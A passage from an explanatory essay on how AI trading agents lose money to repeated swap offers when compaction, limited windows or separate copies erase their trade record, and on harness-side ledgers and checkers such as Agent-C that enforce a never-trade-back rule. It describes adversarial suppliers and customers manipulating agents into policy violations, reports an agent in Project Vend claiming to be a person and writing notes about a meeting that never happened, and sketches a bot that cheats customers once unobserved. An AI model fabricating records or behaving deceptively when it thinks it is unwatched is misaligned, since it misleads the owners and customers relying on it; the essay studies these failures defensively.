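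This extractor would preserve the never-trade-back rule but not the trade record. It reads only the user's messages, but trades appear in suppliers' messages and tool results. Its prompt also excludes background facts that don't imply a rule for the agent's behaviour, and "gave up A at $0" looks like one. A version for trading would have to add an entry after each swap or refusal. Ordinary code could do this without a model, since every swap passes through the harness as a tool call (see "Keeping the record outside the model").

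### Why task scores barely move

Although compaction loses so much, compacting more often does not always hurt agents on long tasks. Salle and colleagues tested this on three demanding benchmarks, in which agents replicate research papers, rebuild programs from scratch, and train small language models. They set the harness to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest, but its scores barely changed, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, clearly did worse when it compacted more often. Its score for replicating papers was 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

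Salle and colleagues' proposed explanation is that these benchmarks have a fixed goal and the agent's progress stays on disk. An agent that forgets what it has programmed can reread its files, but nothing on disk restores a forgotten rule about how to work.

Results in *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) support this explanation. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its trial runs. For each task, they interrupted a successful run, replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long, and let the agent continue. The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. It could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so repeating lost work could use up its allowance.

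Later compaction raised the success rate in programming but lowered it in web search. In programming, the rate rose from 64.0% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the task to 86.1% when it came three quarters of the way through, by which time more of the work was in the files. In web search, where the findings existed only in the conversation, the rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. The researchers note that even in programming, the summary has to include decisions and rejected alternatives that the files don't show.

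A never-trade-back rule depends on a record of the alternatives the agent has rejected. The factory's accounts would show that it now has contract B and has paid $10 in fees. The agent might also find the old contract A in an archive if it thought to look, but the archive wouldn't normally list offers that the agent refused.

Summaries can also distort the information they keep. Chen and colleagues found that some summaries turned tentative evidence into settled conclusions. For the purchasing software, shortening "gave up A at $0" to "A rejected" would be harmful because it would also rule out a discounted A.

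### Rules that disappear over repeated compactions

In one of the benchmarks used by Salle and colleagues, which involves rebuilding programs, there are three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. The rules appear once, in the first message. The summarisation prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65.

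Part of this rise probably reflects which models were still running. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and compacted most often, so it accounts for many of the later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted only 0.51 and compacted much less. But a rule missing from one summary is also unlikely to return in the next, and other experiments found that losses grew with repeated compaction. When Zahn and Chana placed 20 project constraints in a conversation, 91% survived one compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

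Sometimes the first compaction causes most of the loss, and most of what survives it also survives later ones. In the software conversations that Dennis and colleagues used, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 43.2% after the first compaction, then to 36.8% by the third. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a test with twelve facts in which summaries lost about half of them, however many times the agent compacted its memory.

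Summaries also lose real users' instructions about methods more often than their requirements about results. Salle and colleagues examined 269 constraints from 44 coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. A never-trade-back rule resembles the last two groups because it limits how the agent may reach its goal.

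Coding agents were not clearly more likely to break a rule when the summary dropped it. In the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where it had kept it. In the users' sessions, the figures were 29% and 19%, counting only constraints that became relevant again. Both differences could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with a violation, the agent had broken a rule before any compaction.

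Chen found a much stronger link. In 81 trials scored by three independent judges, agents never broke a policy that the summary kept, but broke 40% of those it dropped. The difference makes sense because each of these trials ended with a request for the forbidden action, whereas a coding agent may never have occasion to cheat. A trading agent is like Chen's agents, since every offer to swap back is a request to break the rule.

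### The cost of a record that expires

Suppose the never-trade-back rule stays in the system prompt, but the agent's input otherwise includes only the last w offers and its answers to them. The agent holds either A or B, is always offered the other for $10, and tosses a fair coin whenever the rule permits the swap. After it swaps A for B, it refuses to swap back for the next w offers because its input still shows that it had paid less in total when it gave up A. Once that swap drops out of its input, it accepts each offer with a probability of one half, so the next swap takes two more offers on average.

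The software therefore pays $10 every w + 2 offers, an average loss of 10/(w + 2) dollars per offer. With no history at all, w is 0 and the loss is $5 per offer, or $100 over twenty offers, as in the original example. A longer window reduces the rate, but the total loss keeps growing without limit as offers continue.

The refusals in the window don't prevent this, because they show that the software turned down A at $20, and the rule allows a new offer that is no worse. They help only if the model explains each refusal by mentioning that it gave up A at $0, which puts that record back into the window. A supplier can get around this by waiting while the software deals with other business, or by sending w irrelevant offers that give the model no reason to mention A.

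Summaries make the loss depend on chance. Suppose the harness summarises the history every 100 offers, and each summary keeps the entry about A with probability q. The entry disappears after an average of 1/(1 − q) summaries, and the software makes one losing swap each time this happens. The average loss is 10(1 − q)/100 dollars per offer.

Nobody has measured q, the chance that a record survives one compaction, for trade records, but results from Zahn and Chana give two rough values. Single facts survived one severe compaction 40% of the time. Project constraints survived three compactions 46% of the time, equivalent to about 77% per compaction.

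| What the software's input keeps | Average loss per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000 |
| Last 10 offers | $833 |
| Last 100 offers | $98 |
| Last 1,000 offers | $10 |
| Summary every 100 offers, 40% survival | $60 |
| Summary every 100 offers, 77% survival | $23 |
| Full trade record | At most $10 in total, however many offers |

The summary figures assume that every compaction is equally likely to lose the entry. If entries that survive once usually survive again, as the results from Dennis and colleagues suggest, the software will sometimes resist the pump for much longer. But unless an entry survives forever, the pump eventually starts again, and each new swap creates another entry that the next summary can omit.

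More contracts make the loss larger. If there are five contracts at the same list price, and the software can't rank any of them against the others at these fees, suppliers can lead it from A through B, C and D to E for $40. With a full record, the software stops there, because the next swap would bring fees to $50. With a window of w offers, it can make another four swaps each time the old entries expire. If it accepts every permitted offer, it pays up to $40 every w + 1 offers, compared with $10 when there are only two contracts.

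The supplier can also reduce w by sending longer messages, because context windows are measured in tokens, not offers. If each offer and answer takes 500 tokens, a 100,000-token history holds 200 of them. If the supplier attaches a 50,000-token contract to each offer, the same history holds fewer than two. A harness that limits the length of suppliers' messages would prevent this, but the supplier could still wait for earlier offers to drop out of the history.

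## Keeping the record outside the model

The harness carries out every trade, so it can check each offer against a record before any money moves. Compaction cannot remove this record because the harness stores it outside the model.

### The ledger algorithm

For the purchasing software, the harness would keep a ledger of the current contract, the running total of fees and the lowest recorded total for each kind of contract. When the model asks to accept an offer, the harness takes six steps:

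1. Identify the kind of contract from its terms, and work out the total the software would have paid after accepting it.
2. Look up the lowest recorded total for every kind.
3. Compare the totals. The rule forbids the offer if its total is above the number for its own kind, or at least $50 above the number for any other kind.
4. Refuse a forbidden offer, whatever the model has decided.
5. If the rule allows the offer, enter the contract that the software is about to give up, at its present total, and mark the trade as pending.
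6. Send the acceptance. Once the supplier confirms, update the holding and the running total.

When the model declines an offer, the harness enters that too, unless the entry would be redundant.

Leaving out or weakening a step lets the money pump back in:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifying contracts by number instead of by terms | A comes back under a new number and counts as a new kind, so the harness blocks it only when fees reach $50. The software pays $40. |
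| Keeping the latest total for each kind instead of the lowest | A refused offer of A at $20 replaces the entry for A at $0, and the software accepts the same offer next time. |
| Checking for exact matches instead of comparing | A at $20 does not match A at $0, so the swap goes through. |
| Warning the model instead of refusing | A persistent supplier can still talk the model into the swap. |
| Writing the entry after the trade | A crash in between leaves no record that the software gave up A. |

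The harness writes the entry first because an early entry does no harm. If the trade falls through, the ledger lists A at $0 as given up while the software still holds it. That entry forbids only options worse than A at $0, which the software would refuse anyway. Adding the fee early would do harm, because every later offer would look $10 too expensive. After a crash, the harness should find out which contract is in force before it considers another offer. Database engineers use a similar precaution, called write-ahead logging. (Several copies trading at once need further precautions; see "Sharing one record among copies running at the same time".)

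### Preferences that code can compare

The comparison in step 3 works only if the owner's preferences are in a form that code can apply. For contracts with the same list price, two conditions on the totals are enough. Real contracts have more terms, and the ledger has to include every term that a supplier could make worse. If it stores only the kind of contract and the total paid, a supplier could waive the $10 fee but return A with a 23-month warranty instead of 24, and with 22 months the next time. Every check would pass because the total would never rise.

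The code only needs to recognise when one option is clearly worse than another, and it can leave every other pair unranked. For example, if the owner hasn't decided how much extra warranty would make up for a later delivery, the code can count an offer as worse only when it is no better on any term and worse on at least one.

A language model could make the comparison instead, but it might be inconsistent. In the studies of separate prompts, models nearly always ranked two versions of the same thing correctly, but the dollar values they gave sometimes contradicted their direct choices. It is safer for the model to extract the terms from a supplier's message and for code to compare them. If the model cannot fill in a field, or finds a term that the ledger has no field for, the harness can hold the offer for a person to check. The model could still misread a term, so identifying the offer remains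 the least reliable step.

### Notes that the model keeps

Many agents have simpler memory than a ledger. The designs differ in what triggers a check and in whether the model or the harness makes the comparison.

| Design | What prompts a check | How it finds an entry | What makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | The model chooses to read them | The model looks through the notes | The model |
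| Store searched by similarity | A new message or a search by the model | Closeness in meaning | The model |
| Ledger | Every request to trade | Kind of contract | The harness |

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. After more discussion, the agent said it planned to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

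Anthropic calls memory a substantial challenge in the experiment, but doesn't report whether the agent had written this decision down or reread it. It also suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. The episode therefore shows that having a notes tool is not enough, but it doesn't show that a missing note caused the relapse. Newer models may also use notes better.

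Notes can also record events that never happened. At one point the agent claimed to be a person, and its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had not taken place. A ledger avoids this error if the harness makes entries only from its own tool calls and suppliers' confirmations.

According to *project vend 2*, an unofficial summary of the experiment's second phase, the most effective change was forcing the agent to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The timing of a reminder matters too. *Decision Context* (2026) concludes that an agent cannot evaluate a rule that depends on tool data until the data arrives, and recommends searching the memory again between tool calls. A supplier's offer is this kind of data, so reading the notes once at the start of a session is not enough.

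### Stores searched by similarity

A similarity store converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts the query the same way and returns the entries with the closest embeddings. *CALMem* (2026), for example, returns up to five entries whose similarity to the query is at least 0.4.

A search of the record can miss the relevant entry when an offer is reworded. In a test by *User as Engram* (2026), similarity search was nearly perfect when a query used the stored wording, but succeeded only 60% to 75% of the time when the query was reworded. The test used a small embedding model and only 16 facts, with four rewordings of each. Better search reduces the problem. *memorywire* (2026) combined embeddings with keyword search and found every relevant entry for 42 queries, some of them reworded, in a store of 100 facts, but keywords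 alone would have found many of those entries in such a small store. *Entity-Collision* (2026) found that search by meaning kept its advantage when the stored facts were reworded, while matching on short fragments of text lost its advantage.

Prices are harder to search for. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owned over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, the models did no better than chance. A search may therefore find entries about contract A without favouring the one with the lowest total. If the store contains 100 refusals of A at different prices and the search returns five roughly at random, it has about a 5% chance of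 returning the lowest.

An empty result is also ambiguous, because the software may never have given up anything similar or the search may have missed it. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that better ranking or added keyword search does not fix this, because these methods still find text on the right topic instead of testing whether a record meets exact conditions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of the embedding limits which combinations of entries any query can return. *CALMem* keeps exact facts in a separate store and looks them up by name.

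Many memory systems also use a language model to condense conversations before storing them, which can remove the conditions that make a fact useful. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems. In one example, a character builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories included the hobby and a motivation chart but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model gave a hedged answer instead of no. Using stronger models inside the memory systems did not generally help. Storing conversations word for word prevented this loss but made it harder to retrieve scattered facts together.

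In a trade record, the price is such a condition. A record without redundant entries is usually short, so the harness can read every entry before each trade and has little need for search. Search by meaning is more useful for identifying an offer. It can suggest that a contract with an unfamiliar name resembles A, and code can then compare the terms.

### How Agent-C checks rules about the past

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a general checker called Agent-C. A developer writes rules about an agent's tool calls in a small formal language with five basic statements:

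- **Forall:** every call to a tool meets a condition. For example, no delete command targets a protected folder.
- **Exists:** the agent makes a certain call at some point.
- **Before:** one call requires an earlier one, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order.
- **After:** one call requires a later one, such as closing a file after opening it.
- **Seq:** the agent makes one call and, at some later point, another.

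Developers can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". Conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the outputs of earlier calls, and facts stored in the tools, such as the payment method used for an order.

Agent-C keeps a trace of past calls, with each call's inputs, output and the relevant facts at that moment. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into formal logic. A solver program then checks whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. It considers continuations because later calls may be needed to satisfy a rule, such as one requiring the agent to close every file it opens. If no continuation works, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and makes the model generate another. With open models it can return to the start of the call, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt.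 After a set number of failures, it substitutes a harmless call that reports an error.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C allows a call, the trace still complies once that call is added. The proof takes the rules as given, so it doesn't protect against a badly written rule. It also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data during the check.

Agent-C was tested on simulated customer service for a shop, with 115 ordinary tasks, and for an airline, with 50. Each setting also had 17 tasks in which the customer tried to get the agent to break policy. The unrestricted agents had the policy only in their prompts.

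| Agent with policy only in the prompt | Followed policy, ordinary tasks | Completed tasks within policy | Completed tasks within policy, with Agent-C | Harmful outcome, adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |

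With Agent-C, every agent followed the policy in every run and none caused harm. This mostly confirms that the software works as designed, because Agent-C blocks the violations that the test counts. The completion rates are more informative because they show that blocking calls did not stop the agents from finishing their work. Part of the increase in completion rates comes from the scoring, which counted a task completed by breaking the policy as a failure.

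A checker can help weaker models more. Qwen3-32B followed the shop's policy in only 37.7% of ordinary tasks when it had only the prompt, and Agent-C raised its completion rate from 25.5% to 53.3%. The checks increased its time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Writing the rule in Agent-C's style

In Agent-C's style, with slightly simplified notation, the purchasing version of the never-trade-back rule could look like this:

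```
not Seq(
  swap(gives_up = g, paid_before = p), True,
  swap(receives = n, paid_after = q),
  (n == g and q > p) or (n != g and q >= p + 50)
)
```

The first swap gives up A when the software has paid nothing, so g is A and p is 0. If the model then requests A at $20, n is A and q is 20. Because 20 is more than 0, this call completes the forbidden sequence, and the checker discards it. A request for C at $20 passes because C is a different kind and the price is less than $50 higher. A request for A at a discounted price of −$10 also passes. A second copy of the rule, with a "decline" call in place of the first swap, would cover offers the software declined.

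Agent-C does not allow rules that need the output of a future call or the state of the tools when that call is made. A never-trade-back rule needs only the newest swap and the ones before it, so it is acceptable.

A developer would still need to make three additions. The model supplies the arguments of a call, so it could enter the wrong total and pass the check. The totals should come from the harness's own data, as Agent-C's refund rule looks up the payment method on file. Agent-C also starts each run with an empty trace, so the harness would have to load the trades from earlier sessions. Otherwise a supplier could get around the rule by waiting for the next session. Finally, the rule needs an exception for cases such as the bankruptcy of B's supplier, where the checker would otherwise return only errors.

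For this one rule, the ledger's comparison does the same job without a solver. Agent-C's approach becomes more useful when the owner has many rules that interact.

### What a checker with limited memory can enforce

Security researchers studied rules that depend on past actions long before language models. David Brewer and Michael Nash described a well-known one, the Chinese Wall policy, in 1989. At first, a consultant may read any company's files. Once she has read one bank's files, she may not read a competing bank's, though she can still read an oil company's. The never-trade-back rule also forbids nothing at the start, and each choice narrows the later ones. Both rules depend on a lasting record. If the consultant can log in under a second account with no history, she can read the competing bank's files.

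In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a checker that can only watch actions and stop them can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point and can't be undone later. The never-trade-back rule meets this condition because accepting A at $20 breaks it immediately, but "eventually find a cheaper supplier" does not, because an agent that hasn't found one yet could still do so later.

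Schneider placed no limit on the checker's memory. Philip Fong showed in 2004 that a checker can enforce the Chinese Wall by remembering only which actions have occurred, not their order. That is also enough for the never-trade-back rule if preferences stay the same and each entry includes the total paid at the time. A checker that remembers only the last few actions has the same weakness as a limited window of offers.

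A checker with a fixed amount of memory can enforce the purchasing rule exactly if the number of kinds of contract is also fixed. It cannot do this indefinitely for the dealer in one-off collectibles, whose record grows with every item. A checker that is short of memory can instead enforce a stricter rule that blocks some good trades but still prevents every trade back. For example, the purchasing software could store only the lowest total at which it gave up anything, and refuse every offer above that number. After swapping A for B, it would refuse A at $20, but also C at $20, which the full rule allows.

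### Records that go stale

A ledger that never loses entries can keep some that no longer apply. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how models handle such entries. An agent inherited six one-line memories and could check two of them against their sources before making a business decision. One memory recorded that a targeted discount had lost customers and prohibited its reuse, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. In the main run, agents checked this memory about a fifth of the time, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated version. When Nakayashiki automatically assigned one of the two checks to this memory, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

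An outdated entry in a trade record would similarly make the software refuse good offers. The mistake could go unnoticed, because a refusal incurs no fee and looks cautious. If the harness rechecks every entry before each trade, the model doesn't have to choose which ones to check.

Storing a correction next to the old entry does not reliably stop a model from using the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that newer statements replaced older ones. Both models answered every question correctly when they saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the older model and 87.8% for the newer one. The outdated facts often matched common knowledge while the corrections contradicted it, which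 probably made the test harder than one about changed contract prices would be.

Models have even more trouble when nobody states that a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with cases such as a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. In the simpler cases, it recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked about them directly, but only 30% when the question was worded as if they were still true. A supplier's message could easily be worded that way.

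Chao and colleagues did better with a prototype that decides which old entries remain valid when new information arrives, instead of leaving that decision to the model that answers later. The prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Other designs also store an entry's validity explicitly. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives each entry a source, a scope and a status, so a preference marked as retracted no longer guides choices. *PACMI* (2026) tracks which memories depend on which evidence and keeps old memories because they can still be useful. *MemTxn* (2026) uses code to select the newest version of an entry, but this doesn't establish that the newest version is true. A trading harness should therefore not let suppliers' messages write directly to the ledger.

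### When an entry should expire

Age alone is a poor reason to delete an entry. If entries expired after 30 days, a supplier could collect another $10 fee about once a month.

A change in preferences is a better reason. Suppose the factory takes on urgent orders after the software has swapped to B at $10, and A's faster delivery becomes worth $100 more. A's supplier now offers A at $20. The software clearly prefers A at $20 to B at $10, but the rule forbids the swap because the software gave up A at $0. Refusing would not avoid a loss, since B at $10 is now also worse than A at $0.

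This suggests that an entry should stop counting once the agent's current holding is strictly worse than the option recorded, which code can check. The test also covers the bankruptcy of B's supplier, because having no contract is worse than A at $0. The entry still counts when other suppliers only raise their prices, because the software can stay with B and lose nothing.

Suppliers cannot trigger this test through swaps alone. The software accepts an option only if it is not worse than any existing entry or the contract it replaces, so as long as the preferences stay fixed, the new holding is not worse than anything in the ledger. To trigger the test, a supplier would have to change the stored preferences or take the contract away. Only the owner should therefore be able to edit the preferences, and the contract should not let the supplier cancel at will. If it did, B's supplier could cancel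 repeatedly and charge for reinstatement each time.

When preferences change, the harness should also rebuild the ledger to recover any entries it deleted as redundant. This requires a complete log of past trades and refusals, which the harness can keep on disk without showing it to the model.

If the software learns that A always carried a hidden $60 charge, the harness should correct A's entry from $0 to $60, because the software never had A at $0. If A's supplier adds the charge only after the swap, the entry should stay at $0, because the software did give up A without the charge. To distinguish these cases, the harness must store the original terms and their dates. It should also confirm any correction with someone other than the supplier who would profit from it.

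## Adversaries who trade with copies that share no record

A ledger protects the owner only if every instance that can trade uses it. Suppose the factory's harness starts a new instance for each message from a supplier. The instance's input contains the owner's preferences, the never-trade-back rule, the contract the factory now holds and the new offer, but not how the factory got that contract. The instance has never turned anything down, so the rule allows it to accept any offer.

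### The attack on the purchasing software

B's supplier writes first. An instance sees that the factory has A and can switch to B for $10. It cannot rank the two, and it accepts. Then A's supplier writes, and a new instance sees that the factory has B and can switch to A for $10. It cannot rank them either, and accepts. The factory has A again and $20 less. Neither instance violated the owner's preferences or the rule, and neither had information that would have exposed the problem.

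If each instance accepts with probability one half, 100 offers produce 50 swaps on average and cost $500. The loss falls between $400 and $600 about 95% of the time. In general, n offers at a fee of c per swap cost ncp on average, where p is the chance of acceptance. With a full trade record, the software would pay at most $10, however many offers it received.

Longer conversations reduce the loss, because the rule stops an instance that has swapped A for B from swapping back in the same conversation. The average loss over 100 offers falls to $194 with five offers per conversation, and to $50 with 20. But this helps only if the supplier cannot decide when a conversation ends. A supplier who can will keep asking until an instance accepts, then make the next offer in a new conversation. Instances then accept half of all offers, as before, and the average loss returns to $500.

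### Why the loss keeps growing

The factory cannot recover a fee by changing contracts, so each fee paid makes both contracts worse by the same amount, and the two options in a swap always differ by $10. The hundredth swap, from B with $990 paid in fees to A with $1,000 paid, therefore looks no worse to an instance than the first, and the swapping can continue until the account is empty.

The result is different if only one contract gets worse. Suppose there are no fees, but A's supplier raises A's price by $10 each time the factory returns to it, while B is always offered on its original terms. On the fifth return, A would cost $50 more than B, and any instance would refuse it. The factory can end up at most $40 worse off than when it started, even if no instance remembers anything, because A's current price includes every earlier increase.

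A supplier therefore needs to take something that both options share, which doesn't have to be money. If both suppliers shorten their warranties by a month each time the agent returns, the two contracts get worse together, and the agent can keep swapping until neither has any warranty left.

Showing each instance the total fees paid so far would limit the loss, even without a list of past contracts. An instance that sees a total of $40 can infer that the factory once had some contract at $0. Another swap would bring the total to $50 and leave the factory worse off than it was with that first contract, whichever one it was. The attack would stop at $40 if every instance made this inference.

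### What the supplier needs

The attack has four requirements, and removing any of them stops it or limits it.

The losses add up for one owner only if the copies trade from a common account. If every instance acts for a different owner, each owner pays at most $10 and gets a contract they do not consider worse than the old one. Agents had separate owners in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market that counted. Each employee had one agent in that market and a separate $100 budget, so nobody could play one person's agents against each other.

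To exploit two instances, an adversary generally needs the second to be able to trade away what the first acquired. A partial exception arises when the owner cares only about its total holdings. Suppose a company has two interchangeable factories, one with A and one with B, each with its own permanent instance and trade record. If each instance pays $10 to swap, the company still has one A and one B but has lost $20. Neither instance broke the rule, and neither could have foreseen the loss from a perfect record of its own trades. Each instance can still use its record to avoid trading back, so the loss cannot exceed $10 per instance.

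The factory's losses come from repeated offers, since a single offer costs at most $10 and leaves it with a contract no worse than the one it had. Allowing one swap per quarter would slow the loss to $40 a year but not stop it. The suppliers don't need to conspire, because two competitors that each offer to take over the other's customers for a $10 fee would have the same effect.

For the losses to continue, instances must accept trades in both directions. If an instance gives up A for B with probability a, and B for A with probability b, the average loss per offer over a long series is 2ab/(a + b) times the fee. The table gives the average loss over 100 offers when the first instance holds A.

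| How instances treat the gap | Chance of taking B | Chance of taking A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every offer | 100% | 100% | $1,000 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | $500 |
| Usually choose B | 90% | 10% | $187 |
| Always choose B | 100% | 0% | $10 |
| Keep what the factory has | 0% | 0% | $0 |

The strong position biases described earlier can produce the worst case. A model that always settles the gap in favour of B loses only $10, even though its instances share no record. (Such fixed answers are the subject of "Choice rules that need no record".)

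### One conversation after another, or many at once

In game theory, a player with perfect memory never forgets what it did or knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart (*Conditional Recall*, 2025). A series of fresh conversations lacks the memory of past actions and knowledge, but the trades still happen in a definite order, so the harness could pass a note from each conversation to the next and stop the pump at the second swap. Instances running in parallel may have no such order, and a note written at the end of one conversation arrives too late for another that has already begun.

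Parallel instances also let a supplier look for the one most willing to accept. If ten instances receive the same offer and each has a 50% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 99.9%. If the harness carries out only the first acceptance, the suppliers collect nearly $10 per round instead of $5. If it carries out every acceptance, the factory may end up with several copies of contract B, which could cost far more than the fees.

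Parallel agents made different deals in the Anthropic experiment, which ran four versions of the market at once. Each employee had four agents with no shared record, though only one version led to real exchanges. Across the four, 161 items sold at least twice. If all the deals had been binding, many owners would have sold the same object to more than one buyer. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 in one market and $38 in another. The seller's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 for the $65 sale and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for the $38 sale, so the two weren't identical copies. Still, a buyer who could have approached both agents would have saved $27.

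### The best plan without memory

Since the 1950s, game theorists have studied players who forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines absentmindedness as being unable to recall whether one has been in the same situation before. The purchasing instances are absentminded in this sense because an identical input, such as one where the factory has A and can switch to B for $10, may come up dozens of times.

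The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver won't remember having passed one. Always exiting gives 0, always continuing gives 1, and tossing a coin at each exit gives an average of 1.25. If the driver continues with probability p, the average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which has a maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

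Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver in this example can want to change plans without having learned anything unexpected. A driver who has decided to continue at every exit reaches one and reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 2 on average, more than the 1 the plan promises. The conflict remains even if the driver can choose at random. If the driver recalculates at each exit, assuming that whatever probability seems best now will also apply at the other exit, the only stable answer is to exit with probability 5/9. That gives an average of about 1.19, less than the 4/3 from the best random plan made in advance.

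Piccione and Rubinstein think the driver should obviously follow the best advance plan, but they leave open how to resolve the paradox. In reply, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but do not conflict. Either way, the owner of many copies does better by choosing one policy for all of them in advance than by letting each copy work out its own.

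Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with interpreting the forgetful decision maker as an organisation of many agents who have the same interests and act at different times, so the comparison with copies is more than an analogy. The agents' instructions together make up the organisation's strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein also assume that the decision maker can't use an external device to keep track of what it would forget, which rules out a ledger.

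The purchasing software's best policy without memory is to keep the current contract across every gap, which costs nothing. Always choosing B costs at most $10. A full record could not guarantee a better result against this attack. Lacking a record leads to large losses only when copies answer the same gap differently.

### When memory has value

Copies need more than a fixed answer when the right action depends on what another copy has done. Suppose a machine breaks down and two copies receive the alert at the same moment. A new motor costs $100 and saves the factory $200, but a second motor is useless. If both copies order one, or neither does, the factory gains nothing. If they can't communicate, their best policy is for each to toss a coin, even though tossing coins is so costly in the money pump. The average gain is then $50. With a shared record, only one copy would order, and the factory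 would gain $100.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of benefit as the ratio between the best payoff with perfect memory and the best payoff without it. The ratio is 2 for the two motors, but it can be much larger. In one of the paper's examples, a player must choose left for the first half of a series of rounds and right for the second half, and any mistake ends the game with nothing. A player with memory always wins, while one who forgets each round can do no better than toss a coin every time, which succeeds with a probability of about one in a thousand over ten rounds.

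The researchers also prove that a single player's best plan does just as well without memory if there are no chance events and the player is never absentminded. This suggests a simple substitute for a record in predictable situations. If the harness gives each copy its number, the owner can instruct copy 1 to order the motor and copy 2 not to. Knowing the round number would likewise let the forgetful player win every time.

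Numbering the copies is not enough when chance is involved. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, the player sees which of n equally likely events has occurred and has to give the matching response twice. If the player forgets the event after the first response, the second is right with probability 1/n. A purchasing team would have this problem if one copy learned which of ten motors had failed and another had to order the mounting bracket without being told which one. Offers in an open market are also unpredictable, so a numbered plan written in advance cannot replace information about what other copies did.

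Memory can do harm when other parties respond to it. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a free trial. If it cheats during the trial, the customer leaves with a little compensation, but if it cheats later, it can take all her money. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over does best by behaving honestly both times, so the customer trusts it and both profit. A bot with perfect memory would behave honestly during the trial and steal afterwards. The customer expects this and walks away, which leaves both worse off. The purchasing software, by contrast, would benefit from a reliable record, because suppliers who knew about it would have no reason to attempt the pump.

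### A bet that exploits separate copies

Copies can lose money to a careful counterparty even if their preferences have no gaps. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example that depends on beliefs. In a purchasing version, a shipment is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the supplier knows which. The supplier offers the factory's copies a side bet that pays $1.10 if the shipment is sound and costs $1 if it is faulty. It approaches one copy if the shipment is sound and two if it is faulty.

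A copy that puts the chance of a sound shipment at one half expects to gain five cents, so it accepts the bet. But the owner wins $1.10 once if the shipment is sound and loses $1 twice if it is faulty, for an average loss of 45 cents per shipment. The copies avoid this loss if they take into account how many of them would receive the offer in each case. Over many shipments, two thirds of the offers concern faulty ones, so each accepted bet loses 30 cents on average.

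Piccione and Rubinstein call the result "a sort of 'money pump'". The owner could not detect it from a record of what the factory has given up, because the factory gives up nothing before the bet. The owner needs either to know how many copies the supplier is approaching or to have the copies assume that a counterparty approaches more of them when the bet is bad.

### Whose mistake it is

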